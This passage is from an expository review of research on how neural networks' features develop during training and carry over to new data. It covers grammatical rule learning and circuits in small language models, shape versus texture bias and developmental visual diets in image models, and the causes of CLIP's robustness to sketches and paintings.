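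All of these networks answered in-distribution questions perfectly. A network choosing at random among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't" would get 25% right, so the networks trained without any centre-embedded statements didn't apply the word-order rule to the test sentences either. Every OOD question contains centre embedding, so part of their failure may come from the unfamiliar kind of sentence rather than from a preference for the wrong rule.

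Qin and colleagues' second task avoids this problem. The networks had to change verbs from the past tense to the present, which meant choosing between singular and plural forms. In training sentences such as "The keys to the cabinets are here", both nouns had the same number, so matching the verb to the nearest noun always worked. The out-of-distribution sentences included "The keys to the cabinet are here", where matching the nearest noun gives the wrong verb because "cabinet" is singular and "keys" is plural.

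When only 5% of the training sentences contained a relative clause, such as "that unlock the cabinets", most seeds scored below chance on out-of-distribution sentences with phrases like "to the cabinet". When half did, most seeds got these sentences right. The networks had seen many such phrases in both cases, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference. Training on more relative clauses had changed how the networks handled phrases like "to the cabinet".

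Qin and colleagues attribute this to what the model must predict in different sentences. When the subject is next to its verb, the model can predict the verb's form from pairs of neighbouring words. A relative clause puts a varying number of words between them and adds a verb of its own. A structural rule covers all these cases, while a rule based on position needs a separate version for each distance. This fits the compression account of Marty and colleagues, in which a model adopts a more complex rule once it reduces errors enough to offset the added complexity.

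### Why some runs never settle

On the original data, accuracy on the OOD questions fell to 0% in every run once the network had fitted the training data. The networks therefore learned the word-order rule first, as expected, since easy cues usually have an advantage. OOD accuracy then began to rise, but in many runs it swung widely while in-distribution accuracy stayed perfect.

Qin and colleagues measured these swings by total variation. If A_t is the OOD accuracy at checkpoint t and T is the number of checkpoints, then

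total variation = (1/T) × the sum over t of |A_t − A_{t−1}|.

A run of 300,000 steps with a checkpoint every 2,000 steps has about 150 checkpoints. If accuracy jumps once from 0% to 100% and stays there, the run's total variation is 100/150, or about 0.7 percentage points. If accuracy moves by 30 points between consecutive checkpoints throughout the run, total variation is about 30. A single switch from one rule to the other therefore adds little to total variation, however late it comes.

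Qin and colleagues compared five mixtures of statements with and without centre embedding. In all five, the stable runs ended near 0% or near 100%, and the runs that ended in between were unstable. With some mixtures, the same training data led some seeds to 0% and others to 100%.

The test's design partly explains this, because the two rules disagree on every OOD question. A network that applies one rule consistently scores 0% or 100%, while one that scores 50% probably follows structure for some sentences and word order for others. A small change in the weights can change many answers if the two rules have nearly equal influence, but few if one rule has much more influence than the other. Qin and colleagues didn't measure this difference in influence, but the explanation fits the finding that heads for both rules coexist in one network.

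A network could still be stable at an intermediate score if it always used structure for the same half of the sentences. Something like this happens when the training data have too little variety. Qin and colleagues measured variety by counting the different grammatical trees among the statements. "The dog chased a cat" and "My sister read the book" have the same tree because only their words differ.

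When the centre-embedded statements in the training data used fewer than five syntax trees, training was stable but the networks didn't commit to either rule. With 5 to 20 trees, out-of-distribution accuracy fluctuated during training. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the structural rule. Networks whose training statements all shared one tree applied the structural rule to sentences with that tree or a similar one but guessed on sentences with very different trees, so their feature for structure was holistic but not compositional.

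Variety in the training data determined whether a network learned a general rule, but not which one. That depended on which kind of sentence was most common. When 99% of the statements had no centre embedding, more variety in the remaining 1% made networks commit more reliably to the word-order rule.

These results limit what longer training can explain. Qin and colleagues argue that structural grokking occurs when different parts of the training data favour different rules. If nearly all the data favour one rule, networks adopt it without a long delay. When the data are mixed, longer training gives networks more time to adopt the structural rule, but some runs were still fluctuating at the end, even though the learning rate had fallen steadily. An average over seeds, such as the one Murty and colleagues report, can rise smoothly while individual runs fluctuate. In-distribution accuracy is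 perfect throughout, so it can't show which checkpoint to keep.

These networks learned from an artificial grammar with a vocabulary of only 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently. *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (2025) describes a similar order of learning in transformers trained on other artificial sequences with nested structure. The transformers first memorised the training sequences, then handled new sequences from the same distribution, and only later new combinations of rules.

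### Tracking features through pretraining

During pretraining, large language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or word fragment) in ordinary text. This text contains many kinds of sentence, so researchers usually compare checkpoints from a single training run instead of changing the data.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights and many public checkpoints. Between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, the model's accuracy on a test of subject–verb agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90%. Accuracy then levelled off, although training continued to 286 billion tokens.

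Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint would produce separate dictionaries, with no simple way to match their features. Bayazit and colleagues instead used a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for several checkpoints. It receives the activations of all the checkpoints for the same text. If x_c is the list of activations at checkpoint c, the crosscoder computes the strengths of all the features as

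f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations as D_c f + b_c. The matrices E_c and D_c and the constants b and b_c are all learned. Feature 12, for example, has one strength for a given token but a separate direction in each checkpoint, stored in column 12 of D_c. If a checkpoint doesn't have that feature, training can shrink its column to almost nothing. The training objective follows the same principle as a sparse autoencoder's.

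A feature can be present at a checkpoint without affecting the model's answers, so Bayazit and colleagues also estimated how removing it would change those answers. For example, a model might give "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.2 after "The keys to the old cabinet". The logarithm of the wrong verb's probability divided by the right verb's is ln(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1. If removing a feature makes the two verbs equally likely, the logarithm rises to 0, so the feature's indirect effect is about 1.1. The Relative Indirect Effect is the absolute value of the effect at each checkpoint, divided by the sum of the absolute values across checkpoints. If the effects at three checkpoints are 0.1, 1.1 and 1.0, the shares are about 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45.

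The table gives these shares for five of the features that Bayazit and colleagues examined in Pythia-1B.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
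| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, many of the features that mattered for agreement responded to word fragments or particular words. Later features more often responded to grammatical categories, and new ones continued to appear after accuracy levelled off. Bayazit and colleagues found a similar trend in another model, OLMo-1B, which they followed to 3 trillion tokens. In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, features that worked in several languages replaced some that had worked in only one, though Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages.

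Like shape bias, the Relative Indirect Effect is a share, so a feature's score at the last checkpoint can rise just because the feature matters less at earlier ones. It also ignores the sign of each effect, so it doesn't distinguish features that harm the right answer from features that support it. Bayazit and colleagues reduced the first problem by examining only features with large effects. They interpreted features by reading the passages that activated them most, which they acknowledge is partly subjective. The crosscoders covered only the middle layer, so a feature that moved to another layer would seem to have disappeared.

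Many of the later features are more abstract without being holistic. A network can often recognise a preposition or a plural noun from a single word, so a feature for either can be local. These categories may help the network work out which noun is the subject, but they don't represent that relation. The study also didn't test whether these features keep working on unfamiliar kinds of sentence, so the appearance of more abstract features late in pretraining isn't by itself evidence of stability under distribution shift.

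### Stable behaviour with a changing circuit

Tracing how information about the subject reaches the verb makes the relation between the two easier to study. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) does this for Pythia-1B and ten seeds of a smaller model, Pythia-410M. It uses sentence openings such as "The guard near the doctors" and counts a model as correct only if it chooses the right verb form for both the singular and plural versions of the subject.

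Pythia-1B got 99.0% of these pairs right by step 2,000 of 143,000 (the 4-billion-token checkpoint). By the end of training it got 94.8%, and its mistakes were on sentences where the nearer noun differed in number from the subject. The smaller models' median score also fell, from 96.9% to 91.7%. More training therefore didn't make the models better at ignoring a misleading noun, at least on these sentences.

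The circuit behind the behaviour changed much more. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject by their estimated contribution to the right verb. They then counted how many of the top neurons they needed to account for half of the model's preference, both when they replaced the neurons' activations with averages and when they copied in activations from the other version of the sentence. In Pythia-1B, this number fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, and was 31 at the end of training. It was also lower at the end in all ten smaller models.

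The attention heads that carried information to the verb changed too. Two heads in one of Pythia-1B's last layers carried most of it early in training, but by step 18,000 a head two layers earlier had become the main route. The leading head also changed in six of the ten smaller models. In one of those models, the loss rose suddenly partway through training. The model kept its agreement accuracy, but its final set of 30 important neurons included none of the 12 from an earlier checkpoint. Constant accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a feature has persisted between checkpoints.

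Agreement between networks may also develop separately from learning the task. Rajpal and Goodman (*Invariance before structure*, 2026) studied a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself at each time step. Its 500 units had fixed random connections, and training changed only a small layer that compressed their activity into ten numbers to predict the next input. The inputs came from simulated chaotic systems.

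Rajpal and Goodman trained many versions of the network with different fixed settings and found two phases. Early in training, the compressed activity came to depend less on a network's settings. About 32 epochs (passes through the training data) later, the compressed activity increasingly predicted its own future better than individual units did. The early phase also occurred when the researchers scrambled the prediction targets, so it didn't require the network to learn how the inputs change over time. Their measure compares networks with one another and doesn't test whether any one network's features stay stable under distribution shift. The network is also very different from a language model, so it remains speculative that language models go through two similar phases in pretraining.

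### Do features carry over to other kinds of sentence?

Yao and colleagues tested whether Pythia-1B's final circuit also worked on other sentence structures. They narrowed the circuit to 18 neurons and one attention head using only sentences with a phrase such as "near the doctors" after the subject. They then copied the activations of these parts from a sentence with a plural subject into its singular counterpart, or the reverse. This moved the model's preference 83% of the way to the other verb form on the original kind of sentence, 89% and 80% on sentences with two kinds of relative clause, and 82% on 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia.

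The circuit failed when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The procedure that found the circuit hadn't used the other structures, but Pythia had probably seen many sentences like them in training. Yao and colleagues tested only the last checkpoint this way, so their results can't show whether longer training made the circuit more general.

A test of another grammatical relation does compare checkpoints. In "What did the teacher like?", the object of "like" appears at the front of the sentence, leaving a gap after the verb. "The author, the teacher liked" has the same kind of gap, but this construction, called topicalisation, is much less common in English. A network that detects the gap should predict that the sentence will end after the verb, while after "Did the teacher like" it should predict an object such as "him".

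Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, looked for a direction that encoded this difference in a small language model. The model had learned from text chosen to resemble what English-speaking children might hear or read. If h is the list of activations for a sentence without a gap, h′ is the list for one with a gap, and a is a direction of length one, their intervention replaces h with

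h + a(a·(h′ − h)).

This changes the activations only along the direction *a*. The researchers trained *a* on one construction to make the model predict the continuation that fits a gap, then used it on new examples of the same construction or on the other construction. They scored the change in the log odds between the two continuations, where zero means no effect. The table shows the average scores after 100 million training tokens.

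| Direction trained on | Effect on questions | Effect on topicalised sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalised sentences | 7.82 | 9.79 |

All four effects grew across the 19 checkpoints between 1 million and 100 million tokens, so with more training, a direction found using one construction worked better on the other. Transfer remained incomplete, however. The direction from questions had 63% as much effect on topicalised sentences as their own direction did, and the direction from topicalised sentences had 74% as much effect on questions as theirs did.

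This is the most direct evidence here linking the amount of training to how far a feature carries over, but it has several weaknesses. The effects within each construction grew too, so the direction may have become stronger without becoming more general. Tracking the percentage of the effect that transfers at every checkpoint would help separate greater strength from greater generality. The experiment used only one language model, and both constructions could have appeared in its training data. Desai and Nair also note that punctuation may have influenced the results. A direction that only represented "the sentence can end here" would transfer between the two constructions even if the model didn't connect the gap with the word that fills it.

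## Do longer training and a different order of images give image models more holistic features?

Small language models can switch from a word-order rule to a structural one long after they have fitted their training data. Experiments on image models have found no similar late switch from texture to shape. Changing the images a network receives early in training has a much larger effect than training for longer, but nobody has shown that the resulting features are holistic.

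### Shape and texture over 90 epochs

In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) measured how much of a ResNet-50's internal activity represented shape and how much represented texture at 18 checkpoints over 90 epochs. They repainted each photograph in a set in five textures. This gave them pairs of images with the same shape but different textures, and pairs showing different objects that had only their texture in common.

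The researchers computed the correlation between each neuron's activations for the two images in a pair, across many pairs. A neuron with a high correlation on same-shape pairs must respond to something that stays the same when the texture changes. They then used the total correlations to divide each layer's neurons among shape, texture and everything else.

ResNet-50's layers form five groups, called stages. During training on ImageNet, the share of last-stage neurons classed as shape grew modestly and the share classed as texture shrank modestly. By the end of training, the shares were 17% for shape and 34% for texture. The shape share of the fourth stage hardly grew. Training on stylised images made the shape share grow faster and end slightly above the texture share, at 26% compared with 23%.

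These counts are weak evidence about holistic features. The 9-pixel BagNet, which can't detect how distant parts are arranged, still had 276 shape neurons by this method, compared with 349 in ResNet-50. Two versions of a photograph also have local contours in common, which may be enough to produce a correlation. And the three shares must add up to 100%, so the shape share can rise simply because the texture share falls.

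In a second test, Islam and colleagues froze the network at different points in training and trained a small module on top of it to mark the object's pixels. The score was the overlap between the marked region and the true one, as a percentage of the total area the two covered. It was 77.1% after 10 epochs and 79.4% at the end of training. A module attached to an untrained ResNet-50 scored 58.0%, so about nine tenths of the improvement from training came in the first 10 epochs.

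The silhouette information was not stable under a change of style. For a fully trained network, the score fell from 79.8% on ordinary photographs to 45.7% on repainted ones. Like a probe, the module can't show that the network uses this information.

Longer training doesn't seem to make the network's answers more shape-based. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, gave a ResNet-50 the cue-conflict test every five epochs during ordinary training. Its average shape bias stayed at about 0.43 throughout.

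This result is compatible with the growth that Islam and colleagues measured, since texture still had about twice as many neurons as shape at the end. Under the two-cue model, more epochs may make so little difference because ordinary photographs rarely separate an animal's shape from its texture, so they contain few examples that would correct a reliance on texture.

### Early layers become less robust

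Longer training seems to make image models worse in one respect. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared a ResNet-18's activations for clean photographs with those for corrupted copies. It used centred kernel alignment, which is high when photographs that have similar activations when clean also have similar activations when corrupted.

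In the first layers, this similarity peaked near the start of training and then declined, most of all for severe corruption. In deeper stages it fluctuated without declining. The estimated amount of information shared by the clean and corrupted activations also fell in the first layers but stayed level deeper in the network.

A change in similarity need not affect performance, so Yang and colleagues tested this directly. They froze the first layers from an early, middle or late epoch, retrained the rest of the network, and measured how steeply the loss rose when they altered the inputs. It rose least with layers from the early epoch and most with those from the late epoch. Retraining the rest of the network therefore didn't make up for the change in the first layers.

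Both of the remedies that Yang and colleagues propose keep the first layers close to an early state:

- Early-Phase Stabilization (EPS) freezes the first layers early in training while the other layers continue to learn.
- Asymmetric Weight Reversion (AWR) saves a copy of the first layers early on and restores it later in training. From then on, those layers have a very low learning rate.

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, spanning noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. A standard ResNet-50 classified 39.2% of these images correctly, compared with 42.5% for the EPS remedy and 43.1% for the AWR remedy.

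The remedies that brought this improvement also made other results worse. Yang and colleagues combined each remedy with each of five common training techniques. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by about 2 to 2.5 percentage points in nine of the ten combinations, and error on another collection of corruptions rose in six of the ten.

It's also unclear whether early training creates the robustness or just hasn't removed it yet. EPS freezes the first layers at a chosen epoch. Yang and colleagues varied that epoch from 0 to 40, and robustness was slightly better with earlier freezing. If epoch 0 means before any training, as it does in their published algorithm, then first layers with random weights did at least as well as trained ones. Random weights aren't tuned to fine detail, and ordinary training may make the first layers more sensitive to it.

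This is all consistent with the growth of shape information in the last stage. Neurons in the first layers cover too small a region to encode the arrangement of an animal's parts. Training can make these neurons more sensitive to details that noise and blur destroy, while later layers get better at combining their outputs. Measurements by Islam and colleagues fit this division, since training on stylised images instead of ordinary ones raised the shape share mainly in the last stage and left it almost unchanged in the first three.

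A holistic feature in a later layer depends on the first layers. If noise changes which edges those layers detect, a feature that represents how edges are arranged can fail even though a person can still see the arrangement.

Yang and colleagues suggest that their remedies also move networks from texture towards global shape, because the networks' accuracy on images with shuffled pieces differs from the standard network's. But shuffling also breaks up local contours, so this difference can't establish that the networks use holistic features. They link their method most directly to low-level corruption and don't present it as a solution to every distribution shift.

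### A developmental visual diet

Lu and colleagues changed the training images instead of the training time. Their idea came from human development. Newborns see with little sharpness, contrast or colour, and all three improve as they grow. Children born with cataracts can have lasting difficulty recognising configurations, even after surgery. Lu and colleagues think this is probably because these children missed part of this gradual development.

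The developmental visual diet (DVD) gives each training epoch a simulated age, from birth to 25 years. It then alters the images in three ways, following curves fitted to measurements of human vision at different ages.

The first alteration is blur, which decreases as visual acuity improves. In an image 100 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600 corresponds to a blur with a standard deviation of 4 pixels. At normal adult acuity, 20/20, the standard deviation is about 0.13 pixels.

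The second alteration reduces contrast. A Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and the program deletes every pattern whose power is below a threshold

T = βP(1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1).

Here P is the power of the strongest pattern, t is the simulated age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constant β sets how severe the limit is at first, and λ sets how quickly it relaxes. In one version, β is 0.0001 and λ is 150. If C is 0 at birth, the program deletes every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power. When C reaches 0.5, the threshold halves, and after 150 months the denominator lowers it further.

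The third alteration mixes the colour image with a grey copy, and the share of colour increases with age. Lu and colleagues tested every network on normal images, regardless of how it was trained.

They selected three versions of the diet, which differ mainly in how long the poor vision lasts. Each epoch represents four months of development in DVD-P, two in DVD-B and one in DVD-S. The main comparison used ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 categories. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on it had a median shape bias of 0.34 across the 16 cue-conflict categories and classified 63.0% of ecoset images correctly.

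DVD-P raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy slightly, to 65.0%. DVD-B reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost about 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. DVD-S, which gives up still more accuracy for shape, reached 0.90, within the human range. DVD-B developed a strong shape bias by a simulated age of about 20 months, or 10 epochs, and kept it as the images became clearer. The diet also increased shape bias in eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

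Lu and colleagues chose the three versions from 48 combinations of settings, using accuracy and shape bias on a smaller dataset. They then applied the same settings to ecoset and ImageNet without further tuning, so the method isn't specific to one set of training images. But they used cue-conflict images both to choose the settings and to evaluate the results, so the shape bias may be somewhat higher than it would be on a new test.

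### Why contrast matters more than blur

Earlier research on infant-like training had concentrated on blur. To separate the three alterations, Lu and colleagues trained networks with every combination of them.

| Alterations during training | Shape bias |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.34 |
| Blur | 0.41 |
| Blur and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| Blur, contrast and colour | 0.85 |

Lu and colleagues attribute the effect of contrast to the patterns that the threshold removes. Strong, coarse patterns mostly carry an object's overall structure, while weak patterns add texture without a coherent shape. Blur removes both strong and weak fine patterns but leaves weak coarse ones.

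This also fits the idea that networks favour cues that are easy to extract. If the early images contain little usable texture, the network has to learn other cues that predict the label. In DVD-B, the proportion of cue-conflict images that the network classified by shape rose during training, so the higher shape bias did not come only from classifying fewer images by texture.

The diet also made networks more robust. Under the strongest noise, blur and weather effects, they were about twice as accurate as ordinary networks. The gain on blur comes partly from training on the blurred images in the diet. The gain on noise is more informative, because the diet adds no noise. Contrast again accounted for most of the benefit across corruptions.

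### Does the order of the images matter?

The diet changes both the images and their order. To test the effect of order, Lu and colleagues trained DVD-B with the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order. On average across three seeds, the chronological version had a consistently higher shape bias beyond a simulated age of 20 months, with more shape answers and fewer texture answers.

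However, the two networks differed in more than order, because the chronological one finished on clear images like those in the test, while the shuffled one still received some degraded images near the end. A better control would shuffle only the early images and then give both networks the same ordinary training.

*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) came close to this design. It trained networks without labels on about 35,000 frames from a camera worn by a young child. For the first 30% of training, the images went from blurred to sharp and from nearly grey to full colour, while the training objective encouraged similar activations for neighbouring video frames. The remaining 70% used standard training images. The control mixed the early stages together instead of running them in order.

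Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison with two training objectives and two architectures. In all four cases, the natural order gave a lower error on corrupted ImageNet photographs, by 7 to 23 points on a normalised scale. Order may not explain the whole gap, because the version with the natural order also kept the objective for neighbouring frames during the second phase, while they describe the control's second phase only as standard training.

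A simpler experiment, using videos of single objects, changed only the colour schedule. The error under corruption was 84.8 when colour increased during training, 87.3 when the stages were mixed and 94.1 when colour decreased. Order made a difference here too, but increasing colour was only slightly better than mixing the stages. Decreasing colour may have done worst because training ended on nearly grey images, unlike those in the test.

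Cai and colleagues also conclude that their diet produces a strong preference for shape, but their results support this less well. The diet raised shape bias by 0.1 to 9.3 percentage points compared with standard training. On black silhouettes, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 62.2% in one network but fell from 54.4% to 41.1% in another. These tests used only three object categories, so guessing would give about 33% on the silhouettes.

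The results of Cai and colleagues may differ from those of Lu and colleagues because the diet Cai and colleagues used changes blur and colour but not contrast. Lu and colleagues found that blur and colour have little effect on shape bias by themselves. The two experiments also differ in their training data and objectives, so a direct test would repeat Cai and colleagues' training with the contrast schedule added.

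### Shapes hidden in scenes

Because researchers dispute what cue-conflict scores measure, Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench. It contains 6,874 images in which parts of a scene form the shape of an unrelated object. For example, parts of a medieval village might form a cat. There are 16 shapes and 11 scenes. Shape recall is the percentage of images for which the network's answer matches the hidden shape, and scene recall is the percentage for which it matches the scene. Unlike shape bias, shape recall can't rise merely because scene recall falls.

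| Model | Shape recall |
| --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.71% |
| ResNet-50, stylised training | 14.32% |
| ResNet-50, DVD-P | 16.43% |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | 17.13% |
| ResNet-50, DVD-S | 36.21% |

DVD-S also had a scene recall of only 20.07%, compared with about 60% for other models. Its final activations grouped the images mainly by hidden shape, while the activations of the ordinary and stylised networks grouped them mainly by scene. The DVD-S network tested here was trained on ImageNet, so it is not the one that had a shape bias of 0.90 on ecoset.

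DVD-S also did better than three multimodal language models. The best of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a shape recall of 21.24%. This comparison is less convincing because the published prompt only asks for the best of 1,000 class names, although Lu and colleagues write that they prompted the models to look for the shape. A model that named the scene was therefore following its instructions. The models are also several generations old.

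The comparison among the ResNet-50 networks is much stronger evidence. Stylised training raises shape bias a great deal but did little for shape recall, so the diet seems to change more than the balance between two conflicting cues. Heatmaps of the image regions behind each answer also suggest this. The important regions for DVD-B were spread over the object's shape, while similar heatmaps by Doshi and colleagues showed that a stylised ResNet-50 often relied on small, texture-rich fragments.

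Even so, a network could recognise some hidden shapes without representing how their parts are arranged. Blurring such an image, or squinting at it, can make the hidden outline easier to see, and the diet trains networks heavily on blurred images. A network might then identify the object from one piece of the outline, such as a cat's ear. IllusionBench doesn't control for this, because it doesn't include pairs of images with the same pieces in different arrangements.

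The Configural Shape Score measures holistic features, but no published score seems to exist for a network trained on a developmental diet. Lu and colleagues and Cai and colleagues don't report one, and none of the 86 networks that Doshi and colleagues tested had such training. A high score would be the first good evidence that changing the early images produces holistic features. A low score would suggest that the diet, like stylised and adversarial training, raises shape bias without much effect on the recognition of whole arrangements. Lu and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could train these networks and run the test.

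## How does variety in training images help features carry over to new styles?

The developmental diet varies the clarity of the training images, but all of them are photographs. Training can also include images in other styles, such as paintings and sketches. Sketches have no fur texture, so training on both sketches and photographs could favour features they share. The best-known network trained on such a mixture is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021.

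### CLIP and the cause of its robustness

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Training uses batches of captioned images from the web. If uᵢ is the embedding of image i and vⱼ is the embedding of caption j, the loss for image i is

−ln[exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ)],

where j runs over all the captions in the batch and τ is a learned constant. The loss is low when the image matches its own caption much better than it matches the others. A second term does the same for each caption. To classify a photograph, a user embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the class whose phrase matches best. CLIP can therefore classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels.

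Earlier networks were much less accurate on photographs from sources other than their training data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that the model closed up to 75% of this gap. Adapting CLIP to ImageNet using labeled images removed almost all of the benefit. The paper names the large, varied training set and the use of captions as possible causes, but doesn't separate their effects.

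In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness to shifted images: the number of training images, their variety, captions during training, text phrases during testing, and the loss. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually do better on shifted images too, so the researchers measured effective robustness, which is a network's accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score. If ImageNet-trained networks that score 60% on ImageNet usually score 25% on sketches, a network that scores 60% on ImageNet and 40% on sketches has an effective robustness of 15 percentage points.

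Fang and colleagues found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network to match these photographs with their text and another to predict their labels. The network trained on text was no more robust than expected from its ImageNet accuracy. Large gains in effective robustness came only from changing the training images, so captions seem to have helped mainly by making it possible to train on varied, unlabelled images.

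But web images include many sketches and paintings, so tests on sketches may not have been out-of-distribution for CLIP. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* using LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images. They trained classifiers to separate photographs, which keep fine texture, from renditions such as sketches and paintings, which simplify it. They found that at least 7.9% of LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet images.

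The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images. They also removed photographs from the rendition tests and renditions from the photograph tests.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

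Without renditions in training, CLIP's advantage on renditions mostly disappeared. Larger training sets didn't close the gap between models trained only on photographs and models trained on random images. With 4 million to 57 million training images, the photograph-only models were about 0.4 times as accurate on most of the rendition tests. Photographs still helped with renditions, since models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

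These results also make it more plausible that familiarity with paintings contributes to the high Configural Shape Scores of models trained on web images. They don't show whether CLIP recognises a sketched dog because it has seen sketched dogs, or because it combines what it learned from photographs of dogs with what it learned from sketches of other objects.

### Cats, dogs and sketches

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by controlling which classes appeared in which styles. They mainly used captioned ImageNet photographs and DomainNet, a collection of images from 345 classes in six styles: photographs, sketches, clip art, paintings, infographics and quickdraws (simple doodles).

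The study distinguishes domain generalisation, which means recognising objects in a style absent from training, from compositional generalisation, which means recognising a class in a style when both appeared in training but never together. If training includes photographs of cats and dogs but only cats appear as sketches, recognising a sketched dog requires compositional generalisation.

The researchers compared four training mixtures. In the table, "cats" stands for the 330 classes that could appear as sketches in training, and "dogs" stands for the 15 test classes, which included lions, bananas and tractors.

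| Mixture | Training images in the example | Accuracy on sketched "dogs" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs only | Photographs of cats and dogs | 19.5% |
| Other styles, no sketches | Cats and dogs in every style except sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs and some sketches | Photographs of cats and dogs, sketches of cats | 19.2% |
| Other styles and some sketches | Cats and dogs in every other style, sketches of cats | 28.1% |

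The network had to choose among all 345 classes, so random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time. Kempf and colleagues kept the mixtures similar in size by removing images when they added a style, although the photograph-only set was slightly smaller. Extra images are therefore unlikely to explain the gain of about ten points from other styles. Sketches of the tested classes can't explain it either, because none of these mixtures contained any.

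Variety helped more with some styles than others. Adding the other styles to the training images raised accuracy on clip art from 20.3% to 27.4%, but accuracy on paintings stayed at about 34%. Paintings often contain nearly as much detail as photographs, so features learned from photographs may already have worked on them about as well as features learned from the other styles.

The choice of styles also mattered. When Kempf and colleagues added styles one at a time, clip art and paintings improved accuracy on sketches the most, while infographics and quickdraws had little effect or slightly lowered it. Quickdraws improved accuracy on clip art when added first, but much less when sketches were already in the training set. Kempf and colleagues suggest that models learn similar features from sketches and quickdraws because both consist mostly of grey or black outlines. The number of styles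 is therefore a poor measure of useful variety, as the number of sentences was in the grammar experiments.

The same pattern appeared with other image encoders and with larger sets of captioned images. The gains were smaller with the larger sets, which already contained some sketches and clip art.

### Why seeing some sketches can hurt

Adding sketches of hundreds of classes to the training images brought almost no benefit when a network had to recognise sketches of other classes. Some benefit might be expected, since sketches of cats should at least show the network what sketches look like, and so help it recognise sketches of dogs. Accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%, but this drop is less certain than the lack of benefit. It may be partly chance, because the reported variation across three runs was 1.4 points for the first figure and 0.8 for the second. With the largest set of captioned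 images, adding the sketches raised accuracy by half a point.

Kempf and colleagues suggest that the network learns the shortcut that every sketch belongs to one of the classes that appeared as sketches in training. It may then label a sketched dog "cat" even if it has detected some features of a dog. CLIP's loss gives one reason to expect this. A sketch of a cat will often share a batch with captions about dogs, and the loss pushes the sketch's embedding away from them. No sketch in training has a caption about dogs, so the loss never pulls a sketch's embedding toward one. This pressure doesn't arise if the training set has no sketches.

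To test the idea, the researchers replaced the sketches with sketches of classes that weren't among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on the tested classes rose to 36.9%. Adding sketches of the tested classes to the original mixture gave 44.3%, which serves as an upper limit. So a network that sees no sketches of the tested classes can make up about 70% of the difference in accuracy between training on photographs alone and this upper limit.

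The replacement sketches came from a different collection and covered different classes, which could account for part of the improvement. In a further experiment, Kempf and colleagues kept the sketches of classes outside the answer list and gradually removed the sketched classes on the list. Accuracy rose in most steps, which supports the shortcut explanation.

Even so, the 36.9% network may have the same shortcut. If it associates sketches with the classes it saw as sketches, this does no harm in this test because those classes aren't available as answers. The gain from 28.1% to 36.9% may therefore reflect the list of possible answers more than better features. Making both networks choose among only the 15 tested classes would help to separate these explanations. If their scores became similar, both networks probably had the features needed to recognise the sketches, and the shortcut was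 lowering the 28.1% network's score.

This could also explain why CLIP's accuracy hardly fell in an earlier study that removed training images closely resembling those in the standard tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP used these to generalise compositionally, applying what it learned from sketches of some objects to sketches of others. If so, CLIP needs experience with a style but doesn't need near-copies of the test images.

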